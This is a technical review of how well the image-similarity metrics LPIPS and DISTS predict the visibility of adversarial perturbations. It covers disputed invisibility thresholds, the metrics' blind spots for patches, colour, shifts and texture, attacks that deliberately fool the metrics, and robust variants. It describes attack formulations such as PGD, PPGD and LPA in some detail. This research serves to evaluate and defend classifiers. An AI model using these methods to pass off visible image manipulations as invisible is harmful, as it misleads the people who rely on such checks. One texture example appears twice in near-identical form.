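*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a user study of how similar attacked images look to their originals. It includes some of the same attacks, aimed at an ordinary ResNet-50. DiffAttack scored 0.76 and ACA 0.28. Fazlija and colleagues' participants, who didn't see the originals, ranked ACA above DiffAttack. The two studies used attacks on different classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that an image can differ greatly from its original and still look fairly natural.

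The low correlations show that LPIPS can't replace a study of whether images look suspicious. They are much weaker evidence about whether LPIPS predicts what a viewer would notice with both images side by side, a comparison nobody in this study made.

Comparing whole sets of images works no better. The Fréchet distance, which measures how much the features of the altered set differ from those of the real set, ranked NCF first, although people rated NCF last. TOPIQ's averages have a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the mean human ratings of the six attacks.

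GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, came closer. Fazlija and colleagues gave it instructions based on the participants' and had it rate each image alone. Its average ratings of the six attacks have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings. Six attacks are too few to show which method is better, and the model gave only 29% of AdvPP's images a negative rating, so it missed most of the hardest cases. Rating a full set of 2,966 images cost about $5, compared with roughly $293 for a human study, so a model is useful for discarding obvious failures before recruiting participants.

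### Is there a score below which changes are invisible?

Some papers treat a specific LPIPS value as the limit of visibility. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on neural image compression, in which a small change to the input ruins the decompressed picture. It reports a mean LPIPS of 0.0028 and a maximum of 0.0065, "well below the visibility threshold of 0.01". The paper gives no source or experiment for this threshold where it applies it.

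Other papers use different limits. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) calls an attack with an LPIPS of about 0.24 "reasonably imperceptible", and *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses a threshold of 0.5. The largest of these values is 50 times the smallest. Differences between versions of LPIPS may explain some of the spread, but the papers also describe similar scores differently. *RAID* reports the same average of 0.24 for its images at 16/255 but does not call them imperceptible.

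The chroma-shift results do not fit the LPIPS threshold of 0.01. That attack's mean LPIPS is 0.008 or 0.009, depending on the version, yet participants called its images different 9.5 percentage points more often than they did identical pairs. The gap is about five times its standard error if the answers are treated as independent. An average below 0.01 is therefore not enough to call an attack invisible. Some of the ten photographs may have scored above 0.01, however, so the result doesn't prove that people noticed changes below that score. The same data are also evidence against a DISTS threshold of 0.01, since chroma-shift's averages were 0.008 and 0.010.

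The changes to Kalmykov and colleagues' images are probably very hard to see, simply because they are so small. The images' PSNR of 55.8 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 0.4 steps out of 255, not much more than the 0.29 steps that come from rounding to whole values. The LPIPS threshold is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples. The PGD images used for comparison have a mean LPIPS of 0.545, more than 50 times the threshold. Yet the paper describes the changes to another PGD image, which was made for a different compression model and has an even larger pixel error, as visually imperceptible.

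A threshold can also reject changes that people overlook. In the invented example with nine images, a threshold of 0.25 accepts a change that 40% of viewers notice and rejects one that only 10% notice. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because viewers notice some low-scoring changes more than some high-scoring ones. The 2026 paper on image detectors reports a real case in which JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values than the attack despite introducing what the paper calls significant artefacts.

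*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested the idea of a fixed threshold with images that people judged to be just noticeably different from the original. If a measure matched perception, it would give all such images about the same distance. None of the measures in the study did, including pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's internal responses. The pixel 3-norm (the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes) did best, but its distances still varied considerably. The study didn't test LPIPS with its normalisation and learned weights, so it doesn't show whether those steps would reduce the variation.

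Viewing time and instructions also affect the threshold at which people notice a change, so a cut-off measured under one set of conditions could be too lenient under another, even for the same images.

A team can still measure a cut-off for its own attack. It would first define "invisible", for example as a detection rate no more than five percentage points above the false-alarm rate. It would then show viewers altered and identical pairs across a range of scores, find the highest score at which the altered pairs meet the definition, and check that cut-off on new photographs. If the false-alarm rate is 13%, a test with a 90% chance of confirming that an invisible change stays within five points, at the usual 5% error rate, needs about 775 answers for altered pairs and as many for identical ones. If the false-alarm rate is 4.1%, it needs about 270 of each. Both figures assume independent answers,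 so a study that collects many answers from each person needs more.

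## Image changes that the two metrics misjudge

A cut-off measured for one kind of change can fail for another, because LPIPS and DISTS weigh local damage, colour, movement and texture differently than people do. The metrics make these errors even on images that were not designed to score well. Researchers have measured some of these errors, while others follow from the formulas and still need testing.

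### Small changes in a large picture

LPIPS averages local distances over all positions, so even an obvious change adds little to the score if it covers little of the image. Suppose a patch produces a local distance of 0.5 at 1% of the positions in one layer and no change elsewhere. The layer's score is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Faint noise with a local distance of 0.02 at every position scores 0.02, four times as much, though a viewer might miss the noise and spot the patch at once.

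Deeper layers dilute the patch less. In a 224 by 224 image, a square patch covering 1% of the area is about 22 by 22 pixels. Each position in the last VGG layer depends on a window of up to 196 by 196 pixels, and a patch in the middle of the image overlaps every one of these windows. If the patch changes a fifth of the positions in that layer by 0.1 on average, the layer contributes 0.02, as much as the noise.

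In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) measured the dilution for patches of 84 by 84 pixels, which cover 14% of the image. They computed LPIPS on the patch area and on the whole image. The table gives their results for attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier. The last column shows the whole-image score expected from the patch's area alone.

| Patch attack | LPIPS, patch area | LPIPS, whole image | 14% of the patch score |
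|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Google Patch | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| GDPA | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MPGD (PGD confined to the patch) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The whole-image scores are higher than the patch's area alone would account for, as expected with overlapping windows, but still far below the patch scores. LaVAN and Google Patch can change pixels by any amount, which produces a conspicuous square. Yet their whole-image LPIPS score of 0.18 is lower than the average of 0.24 that *RAID* reports for noise at 16/255, although the two papers may have used different versions of LPIPS.

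Dutta and Zhang also showed 28 people pairs of clean and attacked images and asked which was adversarial. The participants identified the MPGD image 94.5% of the time. They all had a background in machine learning, so other viewers might do worse. Still, a whole-image LPIPS of about 0.05 doesn't guarantee that a patch is hard to see.

The LPIPS software can reveal this problem by returning a map of the distances before averaging instead of a single score. To make the map, it enlarges each layer's grid to the size of the image and adds the grids together. In the one-layer example, the map would show 0.5 at the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a uniform 0.02 for the noise. Reporting the highest average over any small window, along with the usual score, would show that the patch is the larger local change. The map shows where to look but doesn't prove that a change is visible, because no study discussed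 here has established which map values people can see.

DISTS produces no such map because it compares whole feature maps, but it also dilutes changes to small areas. In the DISTS formula, the texture penalty depends on the square of the change in a feature map's average, so halving the area of a small patch cuts that penalty to about a quarter. The formula also implies that the structure penalty falls roughly in proportion to the area.

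Cropping the same region from both images and scoring the crops can substitute for the map. Ding and colleagues trained and tested DISTS on images rescaled to 256 pixels on the shorter side, so a small crop has to be enlarged first. The crop's score is then comparable only with scores for crops of the same size.

### Faint patterns on plain backgrounds

The visibility of a faint pattern depends on how wide its stripes or grains appear to the viewer, and therefore on the viewing distance, which neither the LPIPS nor the DISTS formula includes. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025), Hammou, Cai and colleagues compared 34 metrics with established data on human vision. In one test, they added a small striped pattern to a plain grey image and varied the pattern's contrast and stripe width. In two others, they added the pattern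 to an image that already contained stripes or noise, which make the pattern harder to see.

The first three results columns show how closely each metric followed the human detection thresholds, with 1 as a perfect match. The last column shows the error on a colour test, so lower is better. ST-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS designed to tolerate shifts.

| Metric | Plain background | Over stripes | Over noise | Colour error |
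|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.457 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 | 0.512 |
| ST-LPIPS | 0.396 | 0.495 | 0.408 | 0.652 |
| DISTS | 0.324 | 0.561 | 0.798 | 0.249 |
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 | not tested |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.890 | 0.701 | 0.570 | 0.027 |

LPIPS is much better than PSNR at reproducing how busy surroundings hide a pattern, but on a plain background both LPIPS and DISTS do worse than PSNR. Both metrics also respond most strongly to stripes of different widths from the ones people see best. Their scores are therefore not very reliable when an attack leaves noise in a clear sky or on a white wall.

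ColorVideoVDP has an advantage on the plain background because it is built on the same model of human sensitivity that the researchers used as their reference. The test patterns are also much simpler than adversarial noise. To check an attack, researchers can add its perturbation to a plain grey image and look at the result from a normal viewing distance.

### Colour

Two changes with the same pixel error can get different LPIPS scores because one mainly alters brightness and the other colour. Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) tested this in *CHROMA* by adding noise to the photographs in the RAISE-1k dataset. The noise, which they describe as imperceptible, had a standard deviation of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 steps out of 255.

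The researchers added the noise in four colour spaces, which each describe a colour with three numbers. RGB uses amounts of red, green and blue, while HSV uses hue, saturation and value. YUV and Lab both separate brightness from two colour components, and Lab spaces its colours so that equal steps look roughly equal in size. In each space, the researchers added either the same noise to all three numbers or separately drawn noise to each. They adjusted the noise so that it always had the same power after they converted the images back to RGB.

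Noise added in YUV produced the highest LPIPS, whatever share of the pixels was altered. Using the same noise for all three components instead of separate noise made a large difference in YUV, a smaller one in RGB and HSV, and almost none in Lab. Sotelo and colleagues conclude that LPIPS can underrate some changes in the relation between colour channels.

The experiment shows more about LPIPS than about human vision, because nobody in it compared the images by eye. People are also more sensitive to some colour changes than to others, so a good metric shouldn't give the same score to all noise of equal RGB power. But if all of this noise is invisible, the differences between the scores don't correspond to anything a viewer could see.

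The colour test by Hammou and colleagues compares the metrics with human judgements. It uses grey, red-green and yellow-violet patterns whose contrasts people had matched so that all three looked equally strong. A metric consistent with those judgements would give the three patterns the same distance from a plain image. DISTS has about half the error of LPIPS, and ColorVideoVDP has far less than either.

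This means that LPIPS can rank one recolouring attack as less visible than another merely because the two move colours in different directions. This is an inference from these experiments, which used noise and stripes, whereas recolouring usually changes large areas smoothly.

The DISTS formula suggests that the metric also underrates uniform tints. A tint that raises the red channel's average from 0.50 to 0.55, or about 13 steps out of 255, doesn't change the channel's variance or its covariance with the original. The structure term for that channel stays at 1, and the texture penalty is only 0.05² / (0.50² + 0.55²) = 0.0045. Any larger penalty has to come from the VGG features.

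The metrics can also overestimate how visible a colour change is. *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking* (2023) gives an example where both LPIPS and DISTS rate a blurred image as better than one with a subtle colour shift. Even this one example rules out a simple correction such as raising the scores of all recoloured images.

ColorVideoVDP is a reasonable second metric for a recolouring attack. CIEDE2000, a standard formula for colour differences, is a weaker choice for patterned images because its error in the colour test was 0.593, higher than LPIPS's. Researchers can also tint a few of their own photographs towards several colours, adjust the tints until viewers find them equally strong, and check whether the tinted photographs get similar scores.

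### Shifts of a pixel or two

Shifting an image raises its LPIPS score because LPIPS compares features position by position, and downsampling inside the network adds to the error. AlexNet's first layer applies its filters every four pixels, so after a one-pixel shift it samples different parts of the image, and the new feature maps aren't just shifted copies of the old ones.

Ghildyal and Liu tested this on the triplets in BAPPS, each made up of an original image and two distorted versions. They shifted both distorted images sideways, left the original in place, and counted how often the shift reversed a metric's ranking of which distorted image was closer to the original. A one-pixel shift rarely gives people a reason to change their choice.

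| Metric | 64-pixel images, shift of 1 | 256-pixel images, shift of 1 | 256-pixel images, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 12.27% | 3.59% | 10.82% |
| SSIM | 13.08% | 3.16% | 13.73% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.79% | 2.81% | 3.84% |
| DISTS | 5.57% | 2.85% | 4.03% |
| ST-LPIPS | 3.48% | 0.57–0.66% | 1.50–1.79% |

These percentages count reversed rankings and don't show how far the score rises. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, come closer to measuring that. They had people find the point at which ordinary image damage becomes visible, converted that point into a distance for each metric, and calculated how far an image must shift to produce the same distance.

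On ImageNet photographs, people noticed a shift once it reached 0.23 ± 0.10 degrees of visual angle. The corresponding threshold was 0.05 ± 0.04 degrees for LPIPS, less than a quarter of the human threshold, and 0.13 ± 0.15 degrees for DISTS. These uncertainties are large, so DISTS may not be closer to human perception than LPIPS.

The result was clearer for rotation, where the thresholds were 0.15 degrees for LPIPS and 0.11 for DISTS, against 3.6 for people. The good results for DISTS on rotated images in the LIVE database are consistent with this, because they show that rotation hardly changes how DISTS ranks damaged images. Rotation can still raise all of their scores.

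ST-LPIPS, the shift-tolerant version by Ghildyal and Liu, changes the network to reduce the errors caused by small shifts. The filters in AlexNet's first layer move one pixel at a time instead of four, a blur precedes each remaining reduction in size, and the borders have more padding. With ordinary AlexNet, retrained in the same way, a one-pixel shift reversed 2.87% of the rankings. Blurring, extra padding and steps of two pixels lowered this to 1.46%, and shortening the steps to one pixel lowered it to 0.66%. Moving the blur ahead of the layer's activation function lowered it further, to 0.57%. Agreement with people's choices on BAPPS barely changed, from 70.65% to 70.48%.

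A metric can keep a stable ranking without accurately predicting which shifts people notice. On the researchers' own same-or-different data, ST-LPIPS scored 0.771 with AlexNet, against 0.757 for ordinary LPIPS and 0.766 for DISTS. But it does worse than ordinary LPIPS in the colour test and on patterns over stripes or noise, so it is better as an additional measure than as a replacement.

A simple check is to score each original against a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. If an attack that moves pixels, such as stAdv, scores no higher than this harmless shift, its LPIPS score is little evidence that the change is visible. If the whole altered image is misaligned with the original, for instance because it was cropped differently, the two should be aligned before scoring.

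### Texture

DISTS tolerates rearranged texture because it averages over the whole image, but these averages can also hide a visible change. Suppose a photograph is half clear sky and half forest, and one feature map responds to fine grain, with a response of 0.01 in the sky and 1 in the forest. If an attack makes the sky grainy and raises the response there to 0.05, the whole-image average rises only from 0.505 to 0.525.

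Suppose an image is half sky and half forest, and an attack raises the average of one DISTS feature map from 0.01 to 0.05 in the sky but leaves it at 1 in the forest. The map's overall average rises only from 0.505 to 0.525, which gives a texture penalty of 0.0008. For the sky alone, the penalty would be 0.04² / (0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.62. Including the forest shrinks the penalty but doesn't make the change harder to see for a viewer looking at the sky. Similarly, if an attack smooths one wall and roughens another by the same amount, a map's average may not change, and only the structure term can reflect the damage.

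These examples are calculations, and no study discussed here has tested them on adversarial images. Ding and colleagues addressed the same weakness in A-DISTS, which measures texture and structure in windows of 21 by 21 positions. It distinguishes texture from structure by dividing the variance of the responses in a window by their average. An even texture might have an average of 2 and a variance of 0.2, which gives 0.1. An edge where half the responses are 0 and half are 4 has the same average but a variance of 4, which gives 2.

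The researchers labelled 2,500 texture patches and 2,500 structure patches by hand and fitted a curve that turns this ratio into a probability p that a window shows texture. The similarity in each window is then

p × t + (1 − p) × s

where t and s are the texture and structure terms from DISTS, computed within the window. A-DISTS calculates p for both images and uses the smaller value. If damage adds hard edges to a patch of grass, the window counts mostly as structure and the rearrangement no longer goes unpunished. The final score is 1 minus the average similarity over all windows and feature maps, so A-DISTS can still dilute a small change.

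A-DISTS scored 0.763 and DISTS 0.725 when tested against people's choices between restored or compressed photographs. Most of the gain came from enlarged photographs, where the score rose from 0.704 to 0.781. A-DISTS did slightly worse than DISTS on the real algorithms in BAPPS, at 0.642 against 0.651, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the small size of the patches. A-DISTS is most useful as a check on images that combine smooth and busy areas. If it ranks two attacks differently from DISTS, the smooth areas are worth inspecting.

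LPIPS can also underrate compression damage, as it did for the JPEG images in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*.

### A small edit that changes the correct label

Neither formula accounts for what the image shows. In a street scene of 224 by 224 pixels, two strokes of 3 by 8 pixels each could turn the 3 on a speed-limit sign into an 8. The strokes cover 48 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. Even with a local distance of 1 at each of those positions, they would add only about 0.001 to the first layer of LPIPS. Deeper layers would add more, and DISTS would also change slightly, but neither metric treats these strokes differently from equally large marks on the road.

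The low scores in this example are inferred from the formulas. Sharif and colleagues showed experimentally, using redrawn digits, that small edits can change what people see, but they did not compute LPIPS or DISTS for those digits.

The opposite error, overstating a change, is easier to document. Ding and colleagues show photographs of the same soil taken in different light and from different angles, and some get much higher DISTS scores than others. They explain that DISTS captures only visual appearance.

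A changed label also undermines the claim that the attack succeeded. If the sign now reads 80 and the model answers 80, the model is right, but an automatic evaluation that still uses 30 as the correct answer records an error. To catch such cases, researchers can ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the altered images, and count an attack as successful only if these people still give the original label.

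## Attacks that target the metric or use it as their limit

LPIPS and DISTS give some images inaccurate scores even without an attack, and an attacker can search for images on which they are far less accurate. Both scores are differentiable with respect to the pixel values, so PGD can raise or lower them in the same way that it raises a classifier's loss.

The search can make a metric overrate a change, by giving a high score to something people can't see, or underrate one, by giving a low score to something they notice. Overrating is a problem for copyright filters, which have to recognise slightly altered copies. Underrating matters more for claims of invisibility, because it makes a visible attack appear invisible, but most published tests are designed to find overrating.

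### Faint changes that raise the score

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily a faint change reverses a metric's choice between two distorted patches. They used the 12,227 BAPPS triplets in which all five people had chosen the same patch as closer to the original. In each triplet, they altered the patch that the metric scored as closer, and counted the attack as successful if the metric then scored the other patch as closer.

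One PGD attack took up to 30 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 3.8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores.

The table shows how often each attack reversed a choice that had matched the human one. The last two columns give PGD's results on 256 by 256 pixel images from two other datasets.

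| Metric | Correct before attack | PGD | One pixel | PGD, PieAPP | PGD, CLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% | 6.1% | 99.5% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% | 36.8% | 100% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% | 73.3% | 100% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% | not tested | not tested |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% | 3.7% | 87.0% |

LPIPS matches human judgments more often than L2 and SSIM do, but PGD attacks on BAPPS reverse its rankings more easily than theirs. DISTS is about as accurate as LPIPS and resists PGD much better, though changing a single pixel still reverses two thirds of its rankings.

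The percentages depend heavily on how different the two distorted images are. Ghildyal and Liu kept only the PieAPP comparisons in which more than 85% of people preferred the same image, and they suggest that the wider gap makes these choices harder to reverse. The rate for DISTS ranges from 3.7% to 87.0%, so the 21% on BAPPS doesn't measure its robustness in general. Still, PGD reversed DISTS least often on all three datasets.

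Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see, but didn't test this with viewers. Their example of a one-pixel attack has a root mean square error of 1.38 steps out of 255. In a 64-by-64-pixel patch, that means the pixel's red, green and blue values each moved by roughly 88 steps, which could be visible on a plain background.

An attack on one metric can also mislead others. Researchers used stAdv, which moves pixels, to reverse the choices of LPIPS with AlexNet, and kept 2,726 altered patches that looked unchanged to them. They tested other metrics on these patches, both before and after 20 further steps of PGD against the same version of LPIPS.

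| Metric | Choices reversed, stAdv | Choices reversed, stAdv and PGD |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 26% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% |
| A-DISTS | 7% | 36% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 4% | 13% |

Transfer was much weaker on PieAPP, where images made with PGD against the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed 11.4% of the VGG version's rankings and 4.0% of DISTS's.

*R-LPIPS* tested how far an attack can raise LPIPS. The attack made the network's features as different as possible from those of the original image, within an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Nearly all the validation images from 100 ImageNet classes then had an LPIPS above 0.5, which the paper treats as the point where people notice a change.

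The changes in this experiment may have been visible, so it doesn't show that LPIPS overrated invisible ones. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budget is almost 13/255, and viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of the changes at only 8/255. The paper takes its threshold of 0.5 from the same study, which used it to limit attacks and didn't establish that changes become visible at that value.

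Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, give clearer evidence that LPIPS can overrate a change. They kept the L2 distance from the original small and raised LPIPS as far as they could. With VGG, the score reached 3.12 times the average LPIPS distance between two different photographs in their dataset. Even if viewers could see the change, they would hardly say that the altered photograph resembled its original less than an unrelated photograph did.

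### Visible changes that keep the score low

Kettunen and colleagues also attacked LPIPS in the direction that matters for claims of invisibility. They took a photograph a and a very different photograph b, and set a limit ε equal to the LPIPS between a and a slightly noisy copy of a. They then searched for an image x as close as possible to b without exceeding that limit:

minimise ‖x − b‖² subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε

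If LPIPS matched human perception, the images found by the search would look about as close to the originals as the noisy copies do. Kettunen and colleagues instead describe them as "wildly different" from the originals. Over 30 photographs, their L2 distance from the original averaged 16.2 times that of the noisy copy for LPIPS with VGG, and 15.2 times with SqueezeNet. No viewers rated the images, but differences this large don't require a careful test.

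The reason is that LPIPS responds very unevenly to different changes. For a small change v, the score is approximately

d ≈ ½ vᵀHv

where H is a matrix that records how steeply the score rises in each direction. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and H has the entries 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first value by 0.1 gives a score of 0.5, while the same change to the second gives 0.005. The second value has to change by 1.0 to reach 0.5.

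Kettunen and colleagues estimated, for small changes around ten photographs, that changing an image in the steepest direction raises LPIPS about 112 million times as fast as changing it in the flattest. An attack can therefore raise the score with a tiny change along a steep direction, or keep the score low while making a large change along a flat one. The attacks show that the problem extends to large changes.

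Ghildyal and Liu also reversed their PGD attack. They altered the patch that was further from the original until its LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, was lower than the other patch's. This worked in 59.9% of the cases where LPIPS had matched the human choice, with an average pixel error of 1.27 steps out of 255. The attack barely changed the more damaged patch, so the damage remained even though the patch now had the lower distance.

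A method can lower LPIPS or DISTS in this way without attacking each image separately. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained a separate small network for each metric to alter photographs before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score better. They then asked 531 people to choose between compressed photographs with and without the alteration.

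The prepared photographs had the better LPIPS in 90.0% of pairs, but people preferred them in only 32.2%. For the network trained on DISTS, the figures were 73.8% and 22.4%. So in most pairs, the metric improved but people preferred the unprepared photograph.

The study used only a small number of image pairs and strong compression. Its results table also includes preference scores from a statistical model which, as labelled, favour the prepared photographs two to one, contradicting the percentages in the same table. The text agrees with the percentages, so the labels are probably reversed. The photographs were not adversarial examples, but the study is one of the few to check with people what happens when a program optimises these two metrics.

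### How attacks use LPIPS as a limit

Some attacks replace the pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS. PPGD (perceptual projected gradient descent) and LPA (Lagrangian perceptual attack), the two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, both try to solve

maximise L(x̃) subject to D(x, x̃) ≤ ε

Here x̃ is the altered image and D is their version of LPIPS, without learned weights or squaring. L is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right class, so the classifier is wrong when L is positive.

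PPGD works in small steps. At each step it looks for the pixel changes that raise L the most for a given change in the LPIPS features. If J is the matrix that describes how each feature responds to each pixel value, and g is the gradient of L, the best step points in the direction

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

Near the original image, JᵀJ plays the same role as H in the two-pixel example. If its entries are 100 and 1 and both pixel values affect the classifier equally, PPGD changes the second value 100 times as much as the first. The attack therefore favours changes that barely increase the LPIPS distance. If a step takes the image past the limit, PPGD moves it back.

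LPA turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

L(x̃) − λ max(0, D(x, x̃) − ε)

LPA penalizes an image for exceeding the distance limit, and the penalty is the excess multiplied by a weight, λ. If the limit is 0.5 and the image is at 0.7, a λ of 10 gives a penalty of 2. Below the limit the penalty is 0, so the attack gains nothing from a smaller distance. LPA starts with a λ of 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result exceeds the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still over the limit after the last round, LPA moves it back within the limit.

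An attack is self-bounded if the classifier under attack also computes the LPIPS distance used to limit the attack, and externally bounded if a different network does. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-50 that they had trained to resist self-bounded attacks. They set the limit at 0.25 when ResNet-50 computed the distance and 0.5 when AlexNet did, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large.

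| Attack | Accuracy left, limit from the classifier itself | Accuracy left, limit from AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| LPA | 53.8% | 2.4% |

A self-bounded attack has to change the classifier's prediction while barely changing the features that prediction is based on. With AlexNet as the limit, the attack can change ResNet-50's features freely as long as AlexNet's stay similar. This, along with the classifier's training, probably explains much of the difference. A self-bounded limit also means something different for each classifier, so Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet to compare models.

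### Training a classifier against LPIPS-bounded attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues also used these attacks to make classifiers more robust. Each round of their method, perceptual adversarial training, searches within an LPIPS limit for the altered images that cause the largest errors, then adjusts the classifier to label them correctly. The search uses a faster version of LPA that can exceed the limit.

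On the 100 ImageNet classes, the resulting classifier was right on 32.5% of images no matter which of five attacks was used: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, stAdv or ReColorAdv. Training against L2 attacks gave 12.3%, and training against L-infinity attacks gave 0.5%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for normal training.

The method works because the five attacks have broadly similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances. One LPIPS limit can therefore cover all five, whereas a pixel limit large enough to do so would make training very difficult. This only requires LPIPS to be roughly accurate across kinds of attack, not for each image.

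### Why the optimised score is not independent evidence

An attack that minimises LPIPS will report a low LPIPS whether or not its changes are visible. In this invented example, four altered versions of a photograph all fool a classifier:

| Version | LPIPS | Viewers who notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 10% |
| B | 0.20 | 20% |
| C | 0.28 | 30% |
| D | 0.08 | 40% |

If LPIPS ranks three altered versions of an image correctly but gives the lowest score to a fourth, whose changes are the most visible, an attack that minimises LPIPS will select the fourth. A real attack searches among far more images, so even rare errors can determine the result. LPIPS may therefore agree well with people on images chosen without regard to its score and still be wrong about the images that an attack selects.

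The same problem affects attacks with an LPIPS limit, since the limit itself caps the score. At a limit of 0.5, LPA succeeded on 98.4% of images and PPGD on 68.6%, and viewers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a human study to measure that difference in visibility.

DISTS is a weak check on an attack that optimises LPIPS with VGG, because a change that the shared VGG filters miss can lower both scores. When Siniukov and colleagues tuned photographs for LPIPS, scores on most other metrics got worse, but DISTS scores did not. They suggest this is because the two metrics have a similar structure. PSNR and SSIM revealed the tuning best.

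If the attack optimised LPIPS with AlexNet, DISTS is a somewhat better check because it uses a different network, but the transfer results on BAPPS show that it is not fully independent. An attack that optimised several metrics together would make all of them unsuitable as evidence, including PSNR and SSIM if they were among those optimised.

Dai and colleagues report nine measures, and one reason they give is that optimisation can attack individual quality scores. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, from November 2026, also reports several measures, four of pixels or local structure and three based on deep features. Readers can then see whether the two groups agree, which they couldn't do from a table containing only LPIPS and DISTS.

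Researchers can also compare the attack with ordinary noise, much as Kettunen and colleagues did. They add random noise to the original until it has the same LPIPS distance from the original as the attacked image. If the attacked image has a much lower PSNR than the noisy one, the attack may have exploited changes to which LPIPS hardly responds. This is only a warning sign, because a small shift of the image also lowers PSNR without being obvious. Researchers can settle the question by asking viewers whether the original and attacked images look the same or different.

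### Random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues' own repair, E-LPIPS, compares the two images many times under random transformations and averages the results:

d_E(x, y) = average of d(T(x), T(y))

Each transformation T combines a small shift, flips, a reordering of the colour channels, a change in brightness and sometimes a reduction in size. Both images go through the same T. The metric also uses all of VGG's convolutional layers and the raw image, switches off a random 1% of the network's responses, and replaces max pooling with average pooling. Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 comparisons for a precise score.

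A change that lowers the score in one version of the image may raise it in another, so the attack has to find a change that works in nearly all of them. Kettunen and colleagues repeated their attack with visible changes, using an attacker that knew about the transformations. The attacked images ended up only 3.0 times as far from the original as the noisy copy, compared with 16.2 times for LPIPS. The extra layers and average pooling alone lowered this only to 14.5 times, so most of the gain came from the random steps.

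E-LPIPS is at least as accurate as LPIPS on BAPPS, scoring 69.16% against 68.65% for LPIPS with VGG in the same test. But Kettunen and colleagues don't claim to guarantee its robustness, and it isn't consistently more robust than LPIPS across attacks. In Ghildyal and Liu's transfer test, the stAdv images reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's choices and 6% of LPIPS's with VGG. When the researchers added PGD, the rates were 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS.

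### Adversarial training

R-LPIPS keeps the AlexNet backbone fixed and relearns the channel weights on BAPPS while an attack alters one of the two distorted patches. Averaging the paper's results over the six test sets, accuracy without an attack is slightly lower for R-LPIPS (69.2%) than for LPIPS (69.8%). With an attack of up to 8/255 on one patch, R-LPIPS scores 62.4% and LPIPS scores 59.9%.

The attack in this test was probably weak. Reversing every choice would have brought LPIPS down to about 30%, and Ghildyal and Liu reversed most of its choices with less than half the budget. In a later comparison with a stronger attack, R-LPIPS did much worse.

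The paper also shows that R-LPIPS gives much lower scores than LPIPS to the images from the 0.05 attack, and that LPA fools robust classifiers more often when R-LPIPS sets its limit. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of one such classifier fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. But the paper uses a limit of 0.5 for both metrics, and training on forced choices doesn't determine the scale of the score. If R-LPIPS gives lower scores to all images, both results would follow even if it matches human vision no better than LPIPS does. Evidence that R-LPIPS still gives high scores to visible changes would rule this out.

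### Bounded sensitivity

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a metric that limits mathematically how much a small change can affect the score. LipSim uses a network f that turns each image into a vector of length 1. The design of its layers ensures that changing an image by δ moves its vector by no more than ‖δ‖₂. Networks with this property are called 1-Lipschitz. The distance between two images is

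d(x, y) = 1 − f(x) · f(y)

Because f(y) has length 1, changing x by δ changes this distance by at most ‖δ‖₂.

The same property guarantees some forced choices. If M is the difference between the original's distances to two distorted images, x₀ and x₁, no change to the original with an L2 size below

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

can reverse the choice. With distances of 0.3 and 0.1, M is 0.2. If the vectors of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, R is 0.4.

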